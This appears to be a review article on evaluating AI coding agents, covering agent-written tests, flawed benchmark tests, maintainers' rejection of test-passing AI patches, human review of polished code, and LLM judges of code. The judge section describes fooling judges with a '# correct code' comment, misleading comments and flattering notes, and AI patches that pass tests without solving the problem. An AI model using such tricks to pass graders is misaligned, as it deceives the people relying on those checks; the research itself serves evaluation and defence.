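Misunderstanding doesn't explain these scores. Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working program, so that it could check any expected result. Its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but its tests killed only 38.1% of the mutants. It wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contained. Combining the suites of Claude, Sol and Gemini helped a little, killing 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Claude's alone.

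The mutants were designed to be hard to catch. For 73% of them, only one test in the reference suite fails, and the median suite has 679 tests. Ordinary bugs, by contrast, often break several things at once. The reference suites kill every mutant by construction, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a human tester would have done with the same specification.

*SWE Atlas*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, requires agents to write tests for particular behaviours in existing projects. The tests must all pass, and then all fail once the graders delete the relevant code. Deletion exposes tests that check nothing, but a test that only confirms that a function returns something will also fail once the function is gone, so the benchmark also lists cases that the tests must cover. The best models complete fewer than 45% of its 90 tasks.

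Having tests, or even full coverage, is thus weak evidence that an agent-built library is correct. The mutation score is better evidence, and anyone with the source code and some computing time can calculate it.

### Passing the tests and being merged

Benchmarks of coding agents have the same weakness when their tests are incomplete. The original tests in *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on large software systems, detected 61% of 1,688 faulty variants of the correct solutions. Additional tests written by coding agents raised this to 96%. The new tests targeted the variants that the original tests had missed, so the improvement against other faults may be smaller.

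Goel and colleagues found similar gaps in SWE-bench Verified by removing one block of code at a time from the original developers' fixes. For 33% of the blocks, the benchmark's tests still passed. Nearly all of these blocks did matter, since only 3% still looked unnecessary when the researchers also compared the program's behaviour with and without each block.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a study in March 2026 on how much such gaps matter to software maintainers. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks and decided whether they would merge each one or request changes. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude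 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they were when each issue arose. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. It also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these on this second review.

METR used this 68% to adjust the AI results. For example, if a model's patches pass the automated grader on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge them on 25%, the gap is 35 percentage points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives an adjusted merge rate of about 37%, which reduces the gap to 23 points. The grader's pass rate needs no adjustment, because every human patch passes the grader.

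Across the five models, merge rates averaged 34.9 points below the grader's pass rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) below afterwards. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The result was very similar when a patch counted as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

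The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Code quality.** The patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Damage to other code.** The patch solved the problem but broke something else.
- **Core functionality.** The patch did not properly solve the problem, although the tests had passed.

Code quality is the only one of the three that could be dismissed as a matter of taste, since the other two are failures of correctness that the grader's tests missed. The mix of failures also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus barely improved on its predecessor's merge rate, but more of its failures involved only code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 did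 substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

METR also found that the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, which would mean that benchmarks increasingly overstate how useful agents are. This result is much weaker. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The trend was reversed in scikit-learn.

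The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, and the 47 human patches had probably been revised in this way. Better prompts might also have prevented some of the rejections for style. The maintainers had no continuous integration, which runs a project's tests and linters on each proposed change, although METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. They may also have recognised human patches that their own projects had merged. However, METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

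The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more than a year old by the end of 2026. Newer agents may get a larger share of their passing patches merged, so the 24 points should not be subtracted from a current model's score.

### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the grader. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues. (The 296 AI patches appear to include these 31, because 265 passed the grader.) The grader had rejected a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7% of them. But with only 27 issues, the true share could plausibly be as high as about a fifth, and METR had not chosen the patches at random.

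OpenAI found many more such errors when it audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. The Decoder, a news site, described the February 2026 audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, and at least 59.4% of those 138 (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered the tasks most likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the rest.

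These errors make the highest scores hard to interpret. The leading system scored 97% by September, which means it failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 with faulty tests. A correct solution can pass such a test if it happens to use the wording or function name that the test checks for. A model that saw the original fix during training is more likely to match it.

After this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of this benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced engineers also reviewed each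 flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

The reviewers found four kinds of flaw. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing the feature. Some descriptions left out a requirement that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer. Other descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These three flaws cause correct or reasonable work to fail. The fourth flaw is tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which lets incomplete work pass. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

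OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks has passed about 587. Only 531 tasks remain without the 200 that the agents identified as broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these passes may be correct solutions that matched the tests by chance, and others incomplete solutions that the tests failed to catch. The overall score doesn't distinguish between them, and it counts any correct solutions that the tests rejected as failures. Wrong passes and wrong failures can partly cancel out in an average, but a small difference between two models may still depend on which kinds of broken task each happens to pass.

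Many of these flaws arise because the tasks come from pull requests. Developers wrote the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. The developers had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution.

### Benchmarks of mergeability

Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure directly whether a maintainer would accept the code. The most prominent is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open source projects. More than 20 developers created tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

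For every task, the maintainer lists the criteria that a patch should meet and marks some of them as blockers, meaning that they would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of these. Several kinds of check then decide whether a patch meets the criteria:

| What is checked | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests, which a language model may adapt to different function names or error messages |
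| Existing features, build and style | The project's own commands |
| The agent's tests | They must fail on the original code |
| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines the patch may change |
| Readability and design | A language model compares the patch with written criteria |

Adapting the hidden tests addresses the problem OpenAI found with overly strict tests. How reliably language models judge code is a separate question, discussed below.

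One task shows how a patch can behave correctly and still fail. A C++ project required all warning messages to go through a function called `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through it and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. Users would see the same message, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. In a real project, a reviewer might have pointed out the problem and had a corrected version within minutes.

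A patch that meets every blocker receives a weighted score for all the criteria it satisfies, and any other patch receives zero. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition released a new version with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares models on this version and the previous one, including these five:

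| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The scores are averages, not the percentages of patches that maintainers would merge. The share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average score, because a patch that fails a blocker scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share is at least 45.5%, and probably higher, because few patches will also satisfy every minor criterion.

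The new version separates models much better. The gap between the first and last models in the table grew from about 10 points to 28. This may be partly because its thoroughness criteria require an agent to do things that the request only implies. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

FrontierCode may also be stricter than the projects it draws on. For 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because reviewers found subtle errors in the merged code. Some of the merged code might therefore fail the benchmark. The launch post for the first version gives no score for human contributors, so the results can't be adjusted against a human baseline like METR's 68%.

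Outsiders also have little way to check the benchmark, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. That is a sensible precaution after what happened to SWE-bench Verified, but Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people evaluate coding agents. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading accuracy, but describe it in one place as a lower rate of false positives than SWE-bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the results on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Cognition's own leaderboard and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

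## How human reviewers respond to polished code

Pull request reviewers usually have little time and must decide how closely to read a change before they know whether it is good. If the code's appearance influences that decision, they may check polished code the least.

### How closely to read

Gullstrand Heander (2025) describes code review as a series of decisions in two phases. In the first, the reviewer finds out what the change is for and why someone wants it. In the second, the reviewer works out what the code does, assesses it and plans the rest of the review, for example by deciding whether to run the code. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) call understanding the code both the most important skill for reviewers and their greatest challenge.

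A maintainer with two hours for reviews can spend 12 minutes on each of ten pull requests, but only 3 minutes on each of forty, which is too little to understand most changes. With forty, the maintainer has to read some closely and skim the rest, initially choosing between them based mostly on the description, the size of the change, the author's name and how the code looks.

Surface plausibility is the polished, idiomatic look that makes code seem right before anyone has checked it. The function `fit_within` has clear names and a complete but inaccurate docstring, so a reviewer who skims it has no particular reason to try it on a small picture and discover the fault.

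Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied what practitioners have written about reviewing such code. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and randomly sampled 3,100 of those that dealt with code review in 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in these documents and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

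The theory distinguishes the depth of a review (how much attention the reviewer gives the change) from its effectiveness and efficiency. When code looks plausible on the surface, reviewers examine it in less depth, which makes the review less effective. One practitioner says reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". On this account, reviewers approve polished code quickly because they check less of it, so a quick approval doesn't mean the code was easier to check.

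Heavy workloads also make reviews less thorough, because reviewers get tired or start skimming. Separately, nobody may know why an agent wrote the code as it did. The reviewer then has to work out what the code is for before judging whether it achieves that purpose, and even a careful reviewer may get this wrong.

A reviewer who expects AI-generated code to contain mistakes reads it more closely, takes longer and finds more of them. Reviewers can become less sceptical when polish makes a change look safe, and more sceptical when they see an agent give different answers to the same request.

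If polish makes reviews shallower, maintainability may suffer most. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) found that most of the problems developers fix during review concern how easily the code can evolve.

Agarwal and colleagues make claims about causes but did not measure any effects. Their documents record what people say happens in reviews. The study didn't check whether reviewers really miss more faults in polished code, and collecting more opinions would not have tested this. Reviewers who find a bug in a polished change they approved may well blame the polish and write about it, but they have nothing to report when the change works. Some of the documents also come from companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written others. Agarwal and colleagues therefore present the theory as a set of hypotheses for other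 researchers to test.

### Duplicated logic and polite comments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for signs that reviewers overlook problems in agents' code. They compared pull requests by agents and people, using 3,858 pull requests to Python projects with more than 500 stars. The usual metrics barely differed:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines of code added per changed file | 23.0 | 23.8 |
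| Average lines of code removed per changed file | 25.5 | 16.6 |
| File changes with a complexity score of zero | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| File changes with a complexity score of 10 or more | 6 of 10,112 | 5 of 12,189 |

The largest difference was in the code removed, but it was statistically significant only for multi-line strings, which in Python are often docstrings.

Huang and colleagues then looked for new functions that do the same job as an existing function, which ordinary clone detectors often miss. The researchers used a model that represents each function as a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives functions with similar behaviour vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine measures how close two directions are:

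cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles.

The Max Redundancy Score of a pull request P is

MRS(P) = max over f in N of [ max over g in B of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

Here N is the set of functions that the pull request adds, B is the set of functions the project already had, and v(f) is the vector for function f. The inner maximum finds the existing function most similar to each new one. The outer maximum keeps the highest of these similarities. Suppose a pull request adds two functions to an image resizer that has two already:

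| New function | Similarity to `fit_within` | Similarity to `save_picture` | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shrink_to_box` | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| `read_caption` | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The pull request scores 0.82. Huang and colleagues used the maximum rather than the average because a single overlooked duplicate can cause trouble, as with the copied rounding rule. They also used a tool to exclude functions that a developer had only moved or renamed.

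They calculated this score for 617 pull requests to one repository, crewAI, a framework for building AI agents. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a ratio of 1.87. The score measures similarity and doesn't count duplicates, so the ratio does not mean that agents duplicated 1.87 times as many functions.

Part of the difference could come from how the score is calculated. A pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances to get a high score, even if each function is no more redundant than usual. The formula is also undefined for a pull request that adds no functions, and Huang and colleagues do not explain how they scored these. If they counted them as zero, agents could have a higher average simply because they add functions more often. Two functions may also be similar for a good reason, such as reading related file formats.

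Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on the review comments from the full set of projects. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral and contained more joy and sadness, but less anger, disgust, fear and surprise, than comments on people's pull requests. Overall, reviewers were no more negative about the agents' work. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents' code looks plausible and that this hides its redundancy.

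That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The redundancy scores come from crewAI, while the emotion data come from all the projects, and the study doesn't report how people responded to the most redundant pull requests. A classifier trained on general English text is also a poor substitute for a reviewer's judgement. "Please use the existing function" is neutral in tone, but it is the objection a reviewer who noticed the duplication would make. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry with an agent.

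### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers report being suspicious of AI-generated changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 62.8% of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI-authored ones, 24.3% the same and 10.9% higher. Most (61.1%) said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored pull requests.

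| Respondents who | For people's pull requests | For AI-authored pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
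| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient for AI-authored changes than for people's changes, but more likely to run or inspect the tests. These answers are compatible because an agent's tests can repeat the mistakes in its code, so a sensible reviewer might read the tests before giving any weight to a pass. Respondents reported using different checks for AI-generated code, but about the same number, with an average of 2.9 methods to verify difficult logic compared with 3.0 for people's code.

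Rahman and colleagues asked what makes AI-authored pull requests harder to approve. Of the 158 respondents who gave reasons, about 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29% code that looks right but is wrong, and 27% needless complexity or duplication. At least some reviewers therefore know about the problem that Huang and colleagues measured. One respondent pointed out that duplication is hard to spot when a review shows only the changed files. A reviewer could therefore miss it regardless of how polished the code looks.

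Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found similar reluctance when it asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation after it had passed a project's automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The survey treats these differences as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional explanation from a human.

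Both surveys record intentions. Respondents who are asked how they review a colleague's code, and then how they review AI-generated code, may think about how their answers ought to differ. They may also care more about the subject than most reviewers do. Rahman and colleagues found email addresses for nearly 3,900 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn, but got only 239 usable responses.

The surveys also do not show whether the extra caution is justified. A reviewer who blocks an uncertain change may prevent a serious fault or delay a good improvement.

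### What reviewers do

Reviewers seem less cautious in records from GitHub. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, with less discussion even for changes of the same size. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

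In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for people's pull requests. Projects were then reviewing agents' work about as often as people's, but these records don't show that they reviewed it more often, which the survey answers might suggest.

The surveys and the records do not directly contradict each other. Survey respondents described how they review, while the records include changes that nobody reviewed. A quick merge may also mean that the task was easy, or that the developer had checked the code carefully before opening the pull request. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's depending on how this developer is classified.

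Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code over time and commented on it less. This could be true even while the share of unreviewed changes was falling, if reviews became more common but more superficial.

Experiments can separate these possibilities better because researchers decide what each reviewer sees. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. They also controlled whether the revision was correct, so they could tell good decisions from bad ones.

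The label had no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions. Greater complexity made reviewers accept incorrect revisions more often, but there was no statistical support for the idea that this effect depended on the label.

If reviewers demand more evidence from AI, an AI label should have made them accept fewer revisions. Singh and colleagues may have missed a small effect, and accepting a revision with one click is a much smaller commitment than accepting a whole pull request. Their participants also saw only one of the two labels, so they weren't prompted to compare human and AI authors. The experiment is still better evidence than either survey of how a label changes behaviour, because it recorded decisions.

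The complexity result suggests that reviewers do not reliably compensate when code is hard to understand. It is little evidence about the effect of polish, because complex code can also be neat and idiomatic.

Two smaller experiments did find that labels matter. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 students faulty code from a language model. Students who knew where the code came from were better at checking and repairing it. They also used code-search features more (an average of 4.6 against 2.8), though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The students had to find and fix problems, so a warning may have been more useful to them than to someone who only has to accept or reject a suggestion.

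Rahman and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Y. Huang, Leach and colleagues, a different team from the one that measured redundancy. The 37 students in the experiment accepted pull requests slightly less often when a label attributed the code to a machine, in this case an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change.

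### The missing experiment on polish

None of these experiments varied how polished the code looked, and no published experiment seems to have done so while holding correctness fixed. A related experiment, reported in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), planted defects in a change and varied the position of the files that contained them. Another, reported in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), compared changes that mixed several purposes with changes that developers had split up.

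The maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the tests, so reviewers can find fault with plausible code when asked to judge it carefully. But METR did not compare polished patches with rougher versions of the same patches, so its results can't show how many faults the maintainers missed because of polish.

A direct test would need four versions of the same change: correct and polished, correct and plain, faulty and polished, and faulty and plain. Each reviewer would see one version, and the researchers would record the decision and the time it took. If the practitioners are right, reviewers should accept the faulty version more often when it is polished and spend less time on it.

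The opposite result is also possible, because polish makes code easier to read as well as more convincing. Reviewers can even find a fault by comparing good documentation with the code, as they can with the docstring of `fit_within`.

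## Language models as judges of code quality

When researchers changed how a program looked but not how it behaved, language models' verdicts on it often changed. The same experiment has not been done with human reviewers.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares code. Judges are attractive because tests can't measure readability and human review is slow. FrontierCode uses one to assess readability and design. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes coding agents that use a judge to rank patches before running any of them, and to decide when to ask for human review. Developers of language models also use judges to filter training data and provide rewards during training, as discussed below.

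### How a judge reaches a verdict

Suppose a team wants to know whether `fit_within`, the function with the inaccurate docstring, does what they asked for. A script puts the original request, the code and a rubric that specifies what to assess and how to format the answer into a prompt. The model usually writes its reasoning and then a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", which the script records. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), a judge may instead give a numerical score or rank several candidates.

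A language model that compares two candidates may favour whichever comes first in the prompt. Careful evaluators therefore run each comparison in both orders and discard the verdict if it changes.

Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, compare a correct and a faulty solution to a hard problem, and recorded the probabilities it assigned. The model gave the correct solution, which was shown first, a probability of 0.012. When the researchers added a note describing that solution's tone as confident and constructive, the probability rose to 0.707 and the model chose it instead, although neither program had changed.

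### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested such effects on a larger scale. They collected human-written solutions to beginners' programming contests in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language they took 200 problems, each with one correct solution and one that gave wrong answers, and removed all comments. They then made six edited versions of each program. A language model wrote the comments that misdescribed the code, and three of the researchers checked that it had changed nothing else.

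The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each read the task and one program, reasoned about it, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". GPT-4o's results for Python were as follows:

| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 73.9% |
| A first line reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 71.6% |
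| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 71.4% |
| A first line claiming an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 72.7% |
| An unused function at the top | 77.7% | 32.8% | 72.5% |
| A first line claiming a novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 60.5% | 17.5% | 71.5% |

The last column hardly changes. The edits mostly changed how lenient GPT-4o was towards all programs, without making it much worse at telling correct ones from faulty ones. The ranking might therefore stay the same if every candidate in a comparison had the same comment, but a candidate that is the only one to include "correct code" gets an advantage unrelated to its quality.

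Misleading descriptions changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points across all judges and languages. The average change in the published results for "correct code" is about 16 points. Claiming that the author was a novice changed accuracy by 5.6 points, using random names by 4.3, and adding an unused function by 3.1. Claiming that the author was an expert had small effects, which raised accuracy for some judges and lowered it for others. Results were very similar across the five languages.

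One of the faulty programs was meant to calculate how many power strips someone needs to turn one socket into a given number of sockets. This shorter function has the same fault:

```python
def strips_needed(per_strip, wanted):
    missing = wanted - per_strip
    if missing < 0:
        return 0
    return 1 + ceil(missing / (per_strip - 1))
```

The edited version differs by one comment:

```python
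# correct code
def strips_needed(per_strip, wanted):
    missing = wanted - per_strip
    if missing < 0:
        return 0
    return 1 + ceil(missing / (per_strip - 1))
```

Someone who wants three sockets and has four-socket power strips needs one strip, but both versions of the program return 0. In the study, a judge rejected the original version because of this fault. After the comment was added, the judge's reasoning still included the right answer, 1, but its verdict on the program was "correct".

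Misleading comments also led a judge to reject a correct program. The judge had accepted the program, whose formula ended in "- 1 + 5". After the researchers added the comments, it rejected the formula and proposed a replacement ending in "+ 4", although -1 + 5 equals 4.

Moon and colleagues also varied the length of the random variable names, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. One-letter names made the judge stricter than the original names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length up to 48 letters, although people would probably find such names harder to read.

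### Larger judges and a failed remedy

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. Misleading descriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. They changed the accuracy of the large version of Llama 3.1 by 19.1 points and that of the small version by 11.7.

However, the small models had less room to get worse. The small Llama accepted only 12% of correct Python programs before any edit, so its acceptance rate could fall by at most 12 points, and it fell by 10. With "correct code", which pushes verdicts toward acceptance, the small version of each model was affected slightly more than the large one. The results therefore show that the large models were still misled, but not that they were easier to mislead than the small ones.

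The study tested only one remedy, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote test cases and then worked through the code with them. Misleading descriptions then lowered its acceptance of correct Python programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. But adding "correct code" still raised acceptance by 8.1 points, down from 8.4, and accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge never ran its tests, so it could still be wrong about what the code would return.

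When a model judges correctness, removing comments first would block four of the six edits, but not random names or unused functions. Moon and colleagues did not test comment removal on edited code. It would also make no sense when judging documentation.

Teams can check their own judges by making edits like these, confirming that the code's outputs are the same, and counting how often the verdict changes. They don't need to know whether the code is correct, because the verdict should stay the same either way. Passing this check isn't enough, though, since a judge that rejects everything would also pass. The check also has to suit the quality being judged, because a judge of maintainability should give lower scores to code with random names and false comments.

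### Notes about the candidates

Zhao and colleagues changed the statements about the code in the prompt, but not the code itself. They used 5,352 pairs of answers from the CodeJudgeBench benchmark, each with one correct and one faulty answer. The pairs covered writing code, repairing code and writing tests. The judge had to solve the problem itself before choosing between the answers.

The researchers tested the effect of order and eleven kinds of note. One note, for example, described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. Because the first answer was sometimes the correct one and sometimes the faulty one, the experiment could distinguish better judgement from a preference for the answer with the flattering note. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the correct answer to code-writing problems this often:

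| Description of the first answer | When the correct answer came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Confident in tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| A refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first answer more than 90% of the time, whether or not it was correct. Its accuracy across both answer orders was about 50%, no better than chance.

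A GPT model did much better, choosing the correct answer to about 80% of the code-writing problems without a note. A note calling the correct answer refined raised its accuracy to 89%, and one calling it extended and detailed lowered it to 70%. On test writing, a note that the correct answer had "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered accuracy from 77% to 61%. The researchers report these GPT results only for pairs with the correct answer first, so the increase may reflect the same bias Qwen showed.

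Without notes, GPT's accuracy on code writing was 97% for easy problems and 60% for hard ones, so a note could change the outcome more often on hard problems.

Repeating a comparison is a poor way to find these errors. When Zhao and colleagues repeated each code-writing comparison without a note, GPT gave the same verdict 85% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder 59%. The note about tone raised Qwen's consistency to 86%, because it made Qwen choose the same side almost every time.

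These notes were part of the judge's instructions, which the author of a patch normally can't edit. But a judge that reads the pull request description along with the code might respond to similar claims there, and the author writes that description.

### Length and a judge's own code

Kadam notes that judges' preference for longer answers can distort their readability scores. Moon and colleagues found a similar effect on judgments of correctness. When they added eight unused functions to each Python program, making it about five or six times as long, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of faulty ones, up from 37%. The effect may come from apparent complexity as well as length, since the unused functions increased both.

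In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT both became less likely to choose an answer when it was described as extended. This is the opposite of the effect Moon and colleagues found, but it doesn't contradict their finding, because the description didn't change the answer's length. Experiments that only label an answer as long therefore can't replace experiments with longer code.

The evidence on whether judges favour their own code is also limited, because none of the studies discussed here tested judges on code they had written themselves. Zhao and colleagues told each judge that its own model family had written the first answer. GPT's accuracy in judging changed by less than 0.1 points on code writing and fell by about 3 points on test writing. But a model might favour its own code because the style is familiar, however the code is labelled.

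Scale Labs uses Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the written criteria in SWE Atlas, a benchmark that ranks newer Claude models among others. Scale Labs advises comparing models only under the same version of the judge. That keeps the standard constant, but it would not remove any favouritism toward Claude models. Regrading a sample with another company's model would show whether the ranking depends on the judge.

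### Newer models

No known study has repeated Moon and colleagues' experiment with judges from late 2025 or 2026. The judges in the original experiment are now at least a year and a half old, so its percentages should not be applied to current judges.

Research on how well models understand code offers some indirect evidence. In *TREAT* (2025), misleading comments reduced performance more than any other edit, by 20.0%, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more robust than models that answered without a reasoning step. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict a program's output. The newer GPT-5.2 did substantially worse when the researchers changed the inputs or rewrote the program without changing its meaning.

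So reasoning models probably resist misleading comments better than GPT-4o did, but other harmless edits may still confuse them. Predicting a program's output is also a different task from judging the program, and models have improved since both studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, notes that researchers have done little research on subtle edits that could lead a judge to accept flawed code.

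### Agreement with people

Unlike correctness, readability and design have no single right answer, so researchers usually compare a judge's assessments with people's. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used choices that developers had made between two AI-written responses while working. It included about 500 choices from each of three settings: automatic completions, edits that the developer had requested, and chat answers.

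Thirteen judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, saw each pair in both orders. The researchers also had other people choose between the responses in 30 pairs per setting and compared the majority's choice with the developer's. A random choice would match the developer's 50% of the time.

| Setting | Best judge, consistent verdicts only | Best judge, all pairs | Majority of other people |
|---|---|---|---|
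| Completions | 68% | 61% | 83% |
| Requested edits | 56% | 47% | 67% |
| Chat answers | 67% | 58% | 70% |

The score for all pairs seems to count a judge as wrong when it changes its choice after the order is reversed, which makes a large difference. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically to judge, had the best score in chat on consistent verdicts, but apparently gave a usable, consistent verdict on only about 36% of the pairs.

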